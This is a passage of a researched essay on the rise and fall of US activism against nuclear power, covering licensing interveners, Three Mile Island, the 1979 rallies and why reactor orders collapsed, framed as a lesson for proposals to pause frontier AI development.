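# The decline of US activism against nuclear power after reactor orders stopped, and what it implies for an AI pause

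## What was the US movement against nuclear power, and how large did it grow?

The US movement against nuclear power was a loose coalition of local residents, environmentalists, scientists, lawyers and pacifists who tried to stop electric utilities from building and running nuclear reactors. Its first fights were in the late 1950s. It became a national force in the mid-1970s and drew its largest crowds in 1979, in the months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. By then utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors, and for about three decades they placed no order that led to a finished plant. The mass movement disappeared during that halt. This matters for proposals to pause the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because a pause that seems secure might lose its advocates in the same way. Judging whether the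 halt caused the movement to lose its members requires knowing who they were, what they wanted and how many of them did more than attend a rally.

### Orders, licenses and rates

A nuclear plant began with an order, a contract between a utility and a manufacturer, most often General Electric or Westinghouse. Congress had opened the field to private companies in 1954, but coal and oil were cheap and few utilities were in a hurry to build reactors. *Three Mile Island* (Walker 2004) traces the growth in orders to 1963, when General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek for a fixed $66 million. This was called a turnkey contract, because the buyer had only to turn a key to start the plant. General Electric expected to lose money on it, and the two manufacturers lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such deals before they stopped offering them. But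 the offer started a rush of orders. Utilities ordered 22 reactors between 1955 and 1965, 68 in the next three years, and 44 in 1973 alone.

A utility that had ordered a reactor still needed a construction permit from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The utility submitted a preliminary design and a study of the site, the agency's staff reviewed them, and a three-member licensing board held a public hearing. Construction then took years. The utility next applied for a license to operate the plant, based on the final design, and the board held another hearing if someone with a stake in the outcome asked for one. In 1975 a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over licensing but not the promotion of nuclear power, and it kept both licensing steps.

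Opponents used these hearings to challenge plants. A resident, town or organization that could show an interest in the plant could petition to become a party to the case, or intervener. Interveners could raise objections, demand documents and cross-examine the utility's and the agency's witnesses. They rarely won outright, but even a losing intervention could be expensive for a utility that had borrowed heavily to build a plant, because the utility kept paying interest while it waited for permission to run the plant.

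Money gave opponents a second opening. A utility was usually a local monopoly, and a state commission set its prices. In simplified form, the commission let the company collect each year

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × rate base),

where the rate base is the value of the plant and equipment that the commission accepts as serving customers. With an allowed return of 10 percent, a $1 billion reactor would add $100 million to customers' bills in its first year before anyone had paid for fuel or staff. Many commissions admitted a plant to the rate base only once it was running, which left the utility to carry the cost of construction until then. Joe Shapiro, a physicist and activist in New York, saw what followed from this: money already spent pushed utilities to finish their plants and get them into the rate base, as Shapiro (1980), in *Prospects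 and Problems*, put it to fellow activists. It also meant that an opponent with no view at all on radiation could object to the bill. Protest outside the hearing room may have mattered here too. *The Impact of Social Activism on Corporate Nonmarket Performance*, a study of utilities with nuclear plants between 1970 and 1995, found support for the idea that regulators treat a company less favorably when protesters have openly targeted it, with approval of rate increases as the measure.

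### Interveners and ratepayers

The movement began as local opposition to individual plants. In 1958, residents of Bodega Bay, a fishing harbor north of San Francisco, began to fight Pacific Gas and Electric's plan to build a reactor near the San Andreas Fault, and the company gave up in 1964. Citizens also helped to end projects in Malibu and New York City in the 1960s. Walker describes this early resistance as sporadic and based on local concerns, which were earthquakes in California and population density in New York. A wider fear of radiation, which grew out of the late-1950s dispute over fallout from atmospheric bomb tests, also contributed. Later disputes over the hot water that plants discharged into lakes and rivers, and then over routine releases of radiation, gave people in other towns reasons to object.

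Some of the people who took up these local fights became specialists. Myron Cherry, a young Chicago lawyer, knew little about nuclear power in 1969 when a senior partner told him to give the builders of the Palisades plant in Michigan a "hard time". By 1976 he was saying privately that he wanted to put people in jail. David Comey was teaching Soviet studies at Cornell University when he organized the campaign that stopped a reactor on nearby Cayuga Lake. He went on to work against nuclear plants for a public-interest group in Chicago. Anthony Roisman represented environmental groups that objected to two reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. He argued that the AEC had to look much harder at the environmental impact of the plants it licensed. In 1971 a court agreed with him and applied its ruling to every reactor then under construction or review.

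Ratepayer and consumer groups took part in the other set of hearings, before the state utility commissions. They objected to what a plant would cost and who would pay for it, and they could ally with the interveners without sharing their fears.

### National organizations

By the mid-1970s several national groups with paid staff had joined the movement, though most also worked on other issues. The Sierra Club, with 140,000 members, had refused for years to oppose nuclear power as a whole, and its board voted for a moratorium only in 1974, after a serious internal rift. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a public-interest law firm with about 15,000 members in 1976, was putting a growing share of its resources into nuclear cases. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had two or three hundred members, but Walker thinks it was perhaps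 the most influential of the groups. It intervened in the licensing of the Pilgrim plant near Plymouth, Massachusetts, and in 1971 it challenged the AEC over whether the emergency systems meant to cool an overheating reactor core would work.

The physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford, who more or less made up the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought the press had paid too little attention to that challenge. So in November 1972 they recruited Ralph Nader, a consumer advocate famous for his car safety campaign. Two years later, Nader's conference "Critical Mass '74" drew 750 participants.

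It also exposed a disagreement about the movement's goal. Nader wanted an end to all construction and the fastest possible shutdown of the plants already running. When Kendall told the same conference that he preferred strict limits and a gradual phase-out, the audience groaned. Comey thought engineers could probably make reactors safe, but that doing so would make them too expensive to compete. Cherry wanted nuclear power stopped. An end to new orders would therefore mean different things to different members. People who had organized against a single proposed plant would get all they had asked for if the utility canceled it, whereas Nader's followers would still have dozens of operating reactors to close.

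The movement also tried to restrict nuclear power through ballot measures. In California its supporters collected 400,000 signatures for Proposition 15, which would have stopped new plants, cut the output of existing ones and could eventually have closed them. The industry spent heavily against it, and in June 1976 Californians rejected it by two to one. That November voters in six more states rejected proposals to restrict nuclear power, all by decisive margins. The only win came in 1978, when 63 percent of voters in Montana, which had no nuclear plants, approved sharp restrictions. David Pesonen, who led the California campaign, emphasized that, by his count, a million and a half people had been willing to vote to shut nuclear power down. The movement's supporters were a large minority of voters, but through most of the decade polls showed majorities in favor of building more reactors.

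### The direct-action alliances

The movement's third branch grew out of impatience with hearings and elections. In 1976 opponents of two reactors planned for Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, formed the Clamshell Alliance, a network of local groups that practiced nonviolent civil disobedience. Its actions grew quickly, according to a former staff member writing for Waging Nonviolence (2024). Police arrested 18 New Hampshire residents at the first one, in 1976. In the spring of 1977 about two thousand people occupied the construction site, and police arrested more than 1,400 of them for trespassing. The next large event, a rally with a permit, drew some 18,000 people.

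The 1977 occupation brought Seabrook national attention, and opponents of plants in Indiana, Oklahoma, Missouri, Alabama and California took up similar tactics. The new alliances mostly worked through affinity groups, small groups of people who prepared for actions and went to jail together, and many of the alliances made decisions by consensus. Shapiro belonged to one of them, the SHAD Alliance (Sound-Hudson Against Atomic Development), which combined affinity groups with neighborhood locals in and around New York City. Though his account is friendly, he calls the movement almost exclusively white and petty-bourgeois, and says its favorite tactic excluded anyone who could not risk arrest, such as people on parole, undocumented workers, and workers whose employers would fire them. The affinity groups were also so close-knit that members drifted into them and away from the locals. Most of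 the locals collapsed, and much of the recruiting stopped as a result.

The alliances wanted to do more than stop a plant. Many members hoped that small-scale solar and wind power would bring a more decentralized society, and the pacifists among them saw reactors and nuclear weapons as one problem. Shapiro found "an uneasy truce" between these activists and those who, like Nader, favored elections and legal rallies. The Clamshell Alliance later split over tactics.

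### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, part of the core of the second reactor at Three Mile Island melted, in what the NRC ranks as the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. Just after four in the morning, pumps that supplied water to the reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor was running at 97 percent of full power, according to the President's Commission's account in TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure failed to close, cooling water escaped through it, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply. Two days later Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave, and over the following weekend officials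 worried publicly that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode. The danger passed within days, and Thornburgh withdrew his advice on April 9. The NRC blames the accident on a combination of equipment failures, design problems and workers' errors, and says the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

The accident came at an especially bad time for the industry, twelve days after Columbia Pictures released *The China Syndrome*. In the film, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area "the size of Pennsylvania" uninhabitable.

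### The crowds of 1979

Ten demonstrations took place across the country on the weekend of April 7 and 8. On May 6, protesters marched from the White House to the Capitol in what every account describes as the largest US rally against nuclear power up to that time. *Thousands join nuclear protest* (Rosenfeld, 1979), in Penn State's student newspaper, reported that more than 200 consumer, labor, environmental, women's and peace organizations sponsored the rally and put it together in three weeks. The organizers had expected about 25,000 people. The Michigan Daily's *Carter backs nukes for now* (1979) reported that the marchers came from 26 states on more than 624 buses.

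Estimates of the crowd at the Washington rally ranged from 65,000 to 150,000. United Press International (1979), in *Thousands protest nuclear power*, reported the next day that the US Park Police had counted 65,000 in the early afternoon. Weiss (1979), in *Biggest no-nuke rally rocks Washington*, gives a police range of 65,000 to 75,000 and an organizers' figure of 125,000. Both student newspapers printed ranges that ran up to 150,000. Walker, writing a quarter-century later, settled on 65,000 to 75,000, which seems the safest estimate to use. Even the low end is more than twice the size of the largest earlier crowds, which United Press International put at 20,000 in San Francisco that April and up to 25,000 at Seabrook the year before.

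The speakers asked for different things. California's governor, Jerry Brown, urged the marchers to seek moratoriums on new plants in their own states. The activist Tom Hayden wanted to phase out all 72 operating reactors, and his wife Jane Fonda, the star of *The China Syndrome*, wanted President Jimmy Carter to fire his energy secretary. Carter met the organizers the next day and promised more conservation and alternative energy, but said the existing plants had to keep running.

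The movement peaked in September, with the help of rock music. Jackson Browne, Graham Nash, Bonnie Raitt and John Hall had founded Musicians United for Safe Energy (MUSE) shortly after the accident. *I Don't Offer the Power of My Band Casually* (Wosahla 2022) recounts that Raitt and her colleagues had been playing scattered benefits that raised little, and decided to plan something much bigger, with an album and perhaps a film. MUSE held five concerts at Madison Square Garden in New York from September 19 to 23. Bruce Springsteen's presence all but guaranteed a profit. He reportedly agreed to play on condition that no politicians spoke or received any of the proceeds, and he did not mention nuclear power from the stage.

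On September 23 MUSE held a rally on an empty landfill at the southern end of Manhattan. The New York Times reported nearly 200,000 people, most of them from the New York region and Pennsylvania, and called it the largest such rally to date, according to the summary in Ultimate70s' *Sunday September 23, 1979* (1979). About a dozen similar demonstrations took place nationwide. MUSE's own history, Musicians United for Safe Energy's *Past Shows*, also says almost 200,000, while Vassar's *September 23, 1979* (1979) and Wosahla say more than 200,000. None of the four traces its figure to a police count, and all may well rely on the same estimate. If organizers and journalists overestimated the crowd by as much as those who gave higher estimates apparently did in May, the true number was nearer 100,000. The rally was probably still the movement's largest, though some people may have come mainly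 for the free music by famous performers, so attendance is weak evidence of commitment.

Arrests are a better test, and they stayed high in 1979. Hershberg reported in *Police Arrest 500 Protesters At N.Y. Nuclear Power Protest* that some 15,000 people gathered in June on a beach near the unfinished Shoreham plant on Long Island, and that police arrested more than 500 who climbed the fences. On October 29, demonstrators sat down in the streets of New York's financial district to protest the funding of nuclear power. The Harvard Crimson (1979) reported 1,002 arrests that day. That was fewer than at Seabrook two years earlier, before the Three Mile Island accident, which is said to have transformed the movement.

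### Sympathizers and activists

The best evidence on why concern did or didn't turn into activism comes from the area around Three Mile Island. The sociologists Edward Walsh and Rex Warland followed the protest groups that formed there and interviewed members and other residents to test an argument by the economist Mancur Olson. Olson held that most people will not work for a benefit that everyone will share, because they can enjoy it without contributing. Social scientists call such people free riders. In this case, the benefit was the permanent closure of the plant's undamaged first reactor, which its owner wanted to restart.

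Only 5 percent of residents in the area had no opinion on the restart. Yet *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident* (Walsh and Warland, 1983) found that 87 percent of those who opposed it took no part in the organized opposition. The other 13 percent were active, compared with only 2 percent of the restart's supporters. The study defined activists as members of an organized group, so a resident who signed a petition or went to one march would probably be counted as inactive.

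The reasons people gave for staying out only partly fit Olson's theory. About a quarter reasoned as he would predict, content to let others do the work. The most common reason, given by slightly more people, was not knowing that there was an active organization to join. Those who had joined were more liberal than the free riders, had followed politics more closely before the accident, had more often opposed nuclear power already, and had more contacts outside the area. *Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland 1988), a later study of four of the local groups, identified two separate routes into protest, so prior conviction does not account for everyone. Overall, though, the accident frightened a whole region but mostly activated people who were already somewhat inclined to protest.

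If one in eight opponents joined a group within sight of the cooling towers, the share elsewhere must have been far lower. Some activists suspected this at the time. In an article printed beside Rosenfeld's, Larry Gallone interviewed members of a Penn State group that had formed after the accident. The group had no official name or leader, but it sent about 175 people to the May march. One member thought that many of those at its first meeting had been "riding a band wagon", and another worried that the response in Washington had been too ad hoc.

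Time magazine judged the country as a whole similarly a year after the accident, writing that the active movement was "only slightly stronger" than before, while the number of people who felt uneasy about nuclear power had "swelled enormously". This was one magazine's impression, unsupported by membership figures, and it seems at odds with a rally several times the size of any before the accident. But they could both be true if most of the people on the landfill in September were uneasy rather than active, as the Pennsylvania interviews also suggest. If so, the movement of 1979 had a core of some thousands who would go to jail, attend meetings or sit through a licensing hearing, and a much larger crowd who came because of one accident and had few ties to any organization that could call them back.

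## When and why did utilities stop ordering reactors?

Utilities ordered two reactors in 1978 and none in the rest of the century. Orders had already collapsed in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident and the rallies that followed it, so those rallies did not stop the orders. Interveners, who had been active in hearings since the 1960s, might have helped stop them.

### Orders and cancellations, 1970 to 1985

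The official series on reactor orders is in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. It includes orders by government agencies as well as utilities. The last column gives the number of reactors licensed to run at full power at the end of each year.

| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Licensed reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 |
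| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 81 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 87 |
| 1985 | 0 | 2 | 96 |

From 1970 to 1974 utilities ordered 143 reactors. In the next four years they ordered 13 and canceled 37. Other counts differ by a few reactors (Walker gives 44 orders for 1973) but show the same fall. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 (41 in the official series), according to Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (1998). So the last order that produced a working plant came more than five years before the Three Mile Island accident.

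Hardly anyone could have known at the time that orders had stopped for good. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, could not tell whether the drop was permanent or a gap before the next wave, since orders for expensive equipment usually come in cycles. The magazine *Regulation* described President Carter's energy plans as still placing "heavy reliance" on additional reactors for the next 25 years. Utilities also kept building plants they had ordered before the collapse, and the number of licensed reactors almost doubled between 1975 and 1990, to 112. People living near Seabrook in 1977 could see a reactor being built.

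### The reasons utilities gave

The most thorough account from the period is *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), by the Energy Information Administration, the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy. It covers only reactors that utilities ordered and then canceled, but much the same considerations presumably applied to those they never ordered. By the end of 1982, utilities had canceled 100 reactors, which accounted for 45 percent of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered. They had spent about $10 billion on the canceled reactors.

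The researchers took the reasons for expensive cancellations from state or federal rate commissions' written decisions where these existed, and asked the utilities about the rest. Lower demand forecasts were a stated reason for 52 of the 100 cancellations, financing problems for 44, changing or uncertain regulation for 38, and a lost cost advantage over other fuels for 18. The numbers overlap because most cancellations had two or more reasons. The notes on individual plants rarely mention opponents explicitly. Local citizens had fought the Cayuga Lake reactor, environmentalists had objected to cooling two reactors with water from the Hudson River, and consumer groups had prolonged a delay during which another plant's construction permit expired. A 1976 California law that blocked new plants until the country had dealt with its nuclear waste also contributed to four cancellations.

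These are mostly the utilities' own explanations, and an executive would probably rather blame the economy than a bad decision. The researchers recognized this and checked each reason against data for the whole industry. They concluded that demand, finance and the lost cost advantage mattered most. No utility had given regulation as its only reason, and the researchers argue that regulation couldn't be a sufficient one, because it did its damage by making plants slower and more expensive to build. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, had listed similar reasons for power plants of all kinds, along with doubts about the acceptability and future of nuclear power.

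### Slower growth in demand

Until 1973 utilities expected peak demand, the highest load their plants must meet, to grow by about 7 percent a year or more. At 7 percent, a utility with a peak of 10,000 megawatts would need about 9,700 megawatts more within ten years, or nearly ten large reactors if it built nothing else. Then the Arab oil embargo of 1973 drove up the price of fuel and therefore of electricity, the economy slowed, and customers used less electricity than utilities had planned for. By the early 1980s regional forecasts of growth ranged from 1.8 to 4.2 percent a year. At 3 percent the same utility would need only about 3,400 megawatts more, and could do without six of the ten reactors.

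The timing closely fits the collapse in orders. The trade magazine *Electrical World*, which Montgomery and Quirk cite, estimated that 36 percent of the reactors under construction were delayed in 1974. In most cases the utility itself ordered the delay, typically of about two years.

Demand can't be the whole explanation, though, because it should have affected coal plants too. Between 1972 and 1982 utilities canceled only 39 fossil-fuel plants, with about a fifth of the capacity of the canceled reactors. Reactors were more exposed partly because they took so long to build that utilities had to forecast demand ten or twelve years ahead, and after 1973 those forecasts were usually wrong. Even without growth in demand, a new reactor could have paid for itself in regions that burned a lot of oil and gas by replacing expensive fuel. The Energy Information Administration thought that many of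 the canceled plants would have saved customers money, but utilities first had to be able to pay for them.

### Interest rates and utility finances

Investor-owned utilities, which supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity, once paid for most of their construction out of their own earnings. They raised only 30 percent of the money from outside investors in 1965, but had to raise 53 percent by 1980. The average interest rate on new A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7 percent in 1965 to 10.3 percent in 1975 and 13.4 percent in 1980. In 1965, 89 percent of a sample of utilities had bond ratings high enough to attract most large investors, but by 1975 only 50 percent did.

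Selling stock was no better a way to raise money. In 1965 utility shares sold on average for 2.3 times the book value of the assets behind them, but by 1975 they sold for 0.8 times. Issuing shares below book value dilutes the holdings of existing shareholders, so managers had good reason to build as little as they could, and reactors were their largest projects. Shareholders also didn't bear the full loss when a reactor was canceled. Under the most common arrangement, by the study's estimate, they bore only about a third of it, and ratepayers and taxpayers covered the rest.

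Activists had some influence on utilities' decisions, mostly as ratepayers. The Energy Information Administration notes that consumer activism pressed state commissions to hold down electricity rates just as utilities' costs were rising. In March 1973, seven months before the oil embargo, a Georgia utility deferred two reactors because it had failed to get a rate increase.

Public utilities could usually raise their rates more freely, and had less trouble paying for plants. A major exception was the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency that public utilities in Washington State had set up to build power plants. It took on five reactors at once, then canceled units 4 and 5 in January 1982, when they were about 25 and 17 percent complete, at a cost of $2.25 billion. A public agency has no shareholders to absorb such a loss. In April 1983 the Energy Information Administration wrote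 that customers of public utilities would have to pay for canceled plants in full, because the only alternative was to default on the bonds, which could be disastrous for later borrowing.

In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's municipal utilities had never had the authority to promise payment for units 4 and 5 whether or not the plants ever ran. Without those payments the Supply System could not meet its obligations on $2.25 billion of bonds, and it defaulted that summer. It was the largest municipal default in US history up to then. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of Congress, put unit 1 on the cover of a 1984 report. The Supply System had deferred that unit indefinitely at 60 percent complete, after investing $2.1 billion. OTA wrote in the report that nuclear power was now "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider".

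The default came five years after the last order, so it helps explain why lenders later stayed away, but not why orders stopped. The cancellations that led to it show how badly the finances of building reactors had deteriorated, even for a builder with captive customers and tax advantages.

### Construction costs and safety rules

Reactors were also becoming much more expensive. Montgomery and Quirk found that the construction cost per kilowatt of newly finished reactors rose 136 percent between 1972 and 1976, while construction prices in general rose 49 percent. They left out the turnkey plants, whose prices had hidden the manufacturers' losses. General construction inflation and higher interest rates alone would have raised costs by perhaps 60 percent. The rest of the increase came from new safety and environmental requirements, longer building times, and shortages of labor and materials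 that were worse for reactors than for other projects.

The reactors already running were still economical, but the next generation looked like a poor investment. In 1974, electricity from reactors that had opened the year before cost about 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, including construction, compared with 1.8 cents from coal plants of the same age. By 1982, the Energy Information Administration expected new reactors to have a clear advantage over coal only in New England and the South Atlantic states.

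Much of the change in the rules came well before 1979. The Calvert Cliffs ruling on environmental reviews dates from 1971, and experience with larger reactors kept revealing faults that builders had to correct, sometimes in half-finished plants. The AEC estimated that changes it required between 1971 and 1973 alone added about $90 million to the cost of a 1,000-megawatt plant. Yet 1972 and 1973 were the industry's two busiest years for orders. Utilities may not yet have grasped what the new rules would cost. Still, orders did not collapse until demand weakened and credit tightened.

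After Three Mile Island the NRC issued no operating licenses for ten months, required approved evacuation plans before it would license a plant, and kept adding standards. Utilities had already stopped ordering reactors by then, so the new requirements could only affect plants already on order. The table suggests that this effect was smaller than one might expect. Utilities canceled about nine reactors a year both from 1975 to 1978 and from 1979 to 1985. The comparison somewhat understates the pressure to cancel in the later period, because fewer reactors were left to cancel and more of them were well under way. But the accident didn't set off the wave of cancellations. Lanouette (1985), a journalist who had covered atomic energy for years, likewise concluded that the program had stalled well before the accident.

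### What a delay cost

Delay is where finance, regulation and protest come together, because of the interest on an unfinished plant. Suppose a reactor costs $2 billion before interest. The utility spends this evenly over *n* years, makes each payment at the end of the year, and pays interest at a rate *r*. By completion the plant has cost

total = ($2 billion ÷ *n*) × ((1 + *r*)^*n* − 1) ÷ *r*.

Take an interest rate of 12 percent, which is between what utilities paid on A-rated bonds in 1975 and in 1980. Over ten years the utility spends $200 million a year and the total comes to about $3.5 billion, of which $1.5 billion is interest. Over 15 years it spends only $133 million a year, but the total is about $5.0 billion. The extra five years double the interest bill and buy no additional concrete or steel. (High inflation made the penalty smaller in real terms, since the utility repaid its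 loans in cheaper dollars.)

A year's delay before construction starts costs a utility fairly little, because it has hardly spent anything yet, but a year's delay when the ten-year plant is ready to run costs about $420 million, or more than $1 million a day. So a hearing on an operating license could worry a utility more than one on a construction permit, even if the opponents had no chance of winning.

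### How much of the delay protesters caused

*Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office published in the month of the accident, is the best attempt to divide up the blame. It compared the planned and actual dates for recent reactor projects. Weak demand and trouble with financing had delayed them by more than a year on average. Safety and environmental questions that the NRC had to resolve typically added about six months, and formal and informal public participation added about another six. Duplicated state and federal reviews, bad management and labor disputes together usually added a few months. On these figures, opponents caused a little under a quarter of the delay.

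In the example above, a six-month delay would add about $200 million, or 6 percent, to the cost of a $3.5 billion plant, even if all of it came at the very end, when waiting is most expensive. This is compatible with Cohen (1979), a doctoral dissertation based on licensing cases since 1966, which found that certain kinds of intervention caused major delays and raised a plant's cost by up to 10 percent. Interveners did not force any major changes in the design of the plants they contested.

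The six-month average could be too low. The Congressional Budget Office acknowledged that utilities might overdesign a plant to head off challenges from the public or the NRC's staff. If an overdesigned part then caused a delay, its method would count that delay as mismanagement by the utility. The average also obscures cases such as the Bailly plant in Indiana, where opponents went to court after a long and bitter permit hearing and obtained several stays of construction. At Seabrook, however, a back-and-forth between federal agencies held up construction for more than half a year, according to Regulation. No occupation of the site delayed construction for nearly as long, although the interveners' appeals probably contributed to the back-and-forth.

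The delay caused by interveners is also hard to separate from the delay caused by regulators' own doubts. Among plants that applied for construction permits in 1970, contested cases took 41 months on average and uncontested ones 28, which suggests that opposition added about a year. But four years earlier, uncontested cases had taken only nine months, so the process had become much slower even where nobody objected. The contested plants may also have had more problems to begin with. Cohen argued in *Innovation and Atomic Energy* that licensing took so long mainly because the NRC's own staff was unsure whether reactors were safe. Opponents who tried to stall with procedural maneuvers mostly failed. If Cohen is right, a reform that silenced the interveners would have left most of the licensing delay in place.

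### Markets, regulators or activists

People who wanted more reactors tended to blame the licensing system. In 1978, when Congress was considering a bill to speed up licensing, the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)* said that regulation took up the overwhelming majority of the twelve to fifteen years needed to build a plant. It repeated critics' complaints that interveners used delaying tactics, and noted that Canada could build a more complex reactor in six years. The comparison with Canada is fair and suggests that the US system was slow. But Ehrlich found that no licensing reform would have prevented about two-thirds of the recent delays, because they had causes such as weak demand and lack of money.

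Montgomery and Quirk make a better case for the activists' importance. They knew of no licensing board that had refused a permit, but they argue that interveners won environmental reviews, antitrust reviews and stricter safety standards for every plant. They thought these changes dominated the increase in costs after 1970. They also discuss an earlier study by Irvin Bupp, who concluded that opponents had used licensing to raise the private cost of nuclear power to what those opponents believed was its cost to society. Neither an average delay of six months nor a count of canceled plants would capture an effect like this, because it raised costs even at plants that nobody contested. But Montgomery and Quirk argue from a narrative history and deliberately avoided a statistical test, so their "dominated" is a judgment. They also credit interveners with safety standards that regulators might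 well have adopted anyway as reactors grew larger and faults came to light.

The two sides can both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Montgomery and Quirk explain why reactors became expensive, and the Energy Information Administration explains why utilities gave up on them. Stricter rules, some of which activists had won, made a reactor a slower and riskier purchase than a coal plant. When demand fell and money ran short in 1974 and 1975, utilities dropped their riskiest purchases first. This would explain why the timing followed the economy and why reactors suffered so much more than coal plants. It also suggests that activists had a larger role in what happened next. Utilities' finances improved in late 1975 and 1976 and their general construction plans recovered, but reactor cancellations still exceeded new orders. If reactors had been cheaper, orders might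 have recovered too.

Adair (2001), in *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power*, reverses the usual account and argues that the industry's decline produced the protest movement. Changes in financial and energy markets threatened the industry in the early 1970s, and its supporters in business and government responded with a political defense of nuclear power. This defense showed who controlled decisions about nuclear power, gave opponents a visible target, and persuaded many people at once that they were being treated unjustly. Adair's main example is Seabrook, where the defense was most visible and the Clamshell Alliance formed.

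The dates fit this argument well for the direct-action alliances. The Clamshell Alliance formed in 1976, the year after orders collapsed, and others copied it while utilities were canceling dozens of reactors. But the argument doesn't fit the whole movement. Residents of Bodega Bay were fighting a reactor in 1958, and by 1970 opponents were contesting most applications for construction permits while the industry was booming. The order of events also doesn't prove that the decline caused the protests, because utilities were building many more reactors in the mid-1970s than a decade earlier, which gave more people a reactor to oppose.

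Even without Adair's explanation, the timing fits poorly with the idea that activists stop protesting once reactor orders stop. From 1976 to 1978, utilities ordered nine reactors and canceled 24, while the protests at Seabrook grew from one with 18 arrests to one that drew about 18,000 people.

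## Why did mass protest fade?

Protest against nuclear power kept growing for about four years after reactor orders collapsed, then fell within about a year. In *Useless Protest?*, Giugni (2007) counted the protests that the New York Times reported between 1975 and 1995. Protests against nuclear power rose abruptly from 1976, peaked in the months after Three Mile Island, then quickly dropped to a very low level and stayed there. They were clearly above the period's average from 1977 to 1979 and clearly below it from 1980 to 1982.

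### What the counts include

Giugni counted marches, rallies, blockades, occupations and the occasional violent action. He left out lawsuits, hearings and public statements, because a newspaper reports too few of them to give a fair sample. He also used only the Sunday and Monday editions, which mostly cover weekend events. The mass sit-in of October 1979 in New York's financial district took place on a Monday, so it would normally have fallen outside the sample. He counted each event once, regardless of how many people attended.

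A second count avoids the weekend problem. Piazza and Perretti (2019), in *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism*, used a Stanford database that covers every issue of the Times. They found reports of 341 protests against nuclear power from 1960 to 1995, again peaking in 1979. At least 91 of these, more than a quarter, were in the two busiest years. To check whether relying on a New York newspaper skewed the results, they also searched about 1,400 local papers for articles about nuclear protests. The yearly totals closely matched those from the Times, except in 1986.

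Crowds shrank even faster than the number of events. Between 100,000 and 200,000 people came to the rally in Manhattan in September 1979. Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant in Colorado, drew 10,000 demonstrators the following April, and a rally near the San Onofre reactors in southern California drew about 15,000 in June. Shapiro, writing that summer, thought the movement had already "lost considerable momentum". But its largest mass arrest came in September 1981. People willing to attend a rally left well before those willing to go to jail, so one cause may not explain both losses.

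### Fewer reactors to fight

Protest may have faded because activists ran out of reactors to oppose. Giugni thinks this was part of the reason, since the industry nearly collapsed after Three Mile Island. If so, protest should have died down as utilities canceled plants and lasted longest where they kept building them.

But protesters still had many reactors to oppose in 1980. About forty that were unfinished or unlicensed when the mass protests faded had opened by 1990. Protests had also never closely matched where reactors were planned or built. Piazza and Perretti found relatively few protests in the South and the Midwest, where utilities had proposed many reactors. There were many protests in California and the Pacific Northwest, despite few proposed reactors.

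Piazza and Perretti also tested how protest changed after a utility canceled or completed a reactor. They followed about 2,000 counties within 100 miles of a proposed reactor. Each canceled reactor nearby was associated with 27 percent more protest against nuclear power, and each completed one with 14 percent less. They argue that a victory encourages activists and attracts recruits, while a defeat makes supporters lose trust in the group.

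Their main example is from Massachusetts. In 1974 Sam Lovejoy, a farmer, sabotaged a weather tower at the site of a planned nuclear plant in Montague, then turned himself in with a four-page statement of his reasons. The utility postponed the plant indefinitely the next year. Lovejoy and other local activists went on to help found the Clamshell Alliance, and protest later spread to two nearby operating plants that had drawn little attention before.

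The 27 percent is easy to misread, though, because it assumes that the number of reactors still planned nearby stays the same. A cancellation also removes one reactor from the plans, and in the same model each planned reactor went with about 28 percent more protest. Effects in this kind of model add up inside an exponential, so the combined change is

exp(0.2395 − 0.2453) ≈ 0.99 for a cancellation, and

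exp(−0.2009 − 0.2453) ≈ 0.64 for a completion.

On these estimates, a cancellation left local protest about where it had been, and a completion reduced it by about a third.

The estimates are rough because protests were rare, averaging one per county every 200 years, and because the main models don't fully separate the effect of a cancellation from other national events in the same year. A simpler model that accounts for each year separately gives effects in the same directions. Still, the estimates show no sign that canceling reactors led activists to stop protesting, and some sign should be visible if it had.

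### The Clamshell split

In New England the movement broke up over its own methods. After the 1977 occupation of the Seabrook site, the state held protesters for two weeks, many of them in National Guard armories. The publicity made the Clamshell Alliance famous for nonviolent civil disobedience and for deciding by consensus, which meant a proposal passed only if nobody objected strongly enough to block it. Local groups discussed each proposal and sent representatives to a regional committee. If the committee changed a proposal, the representatives were supposed to take it back to their groups.

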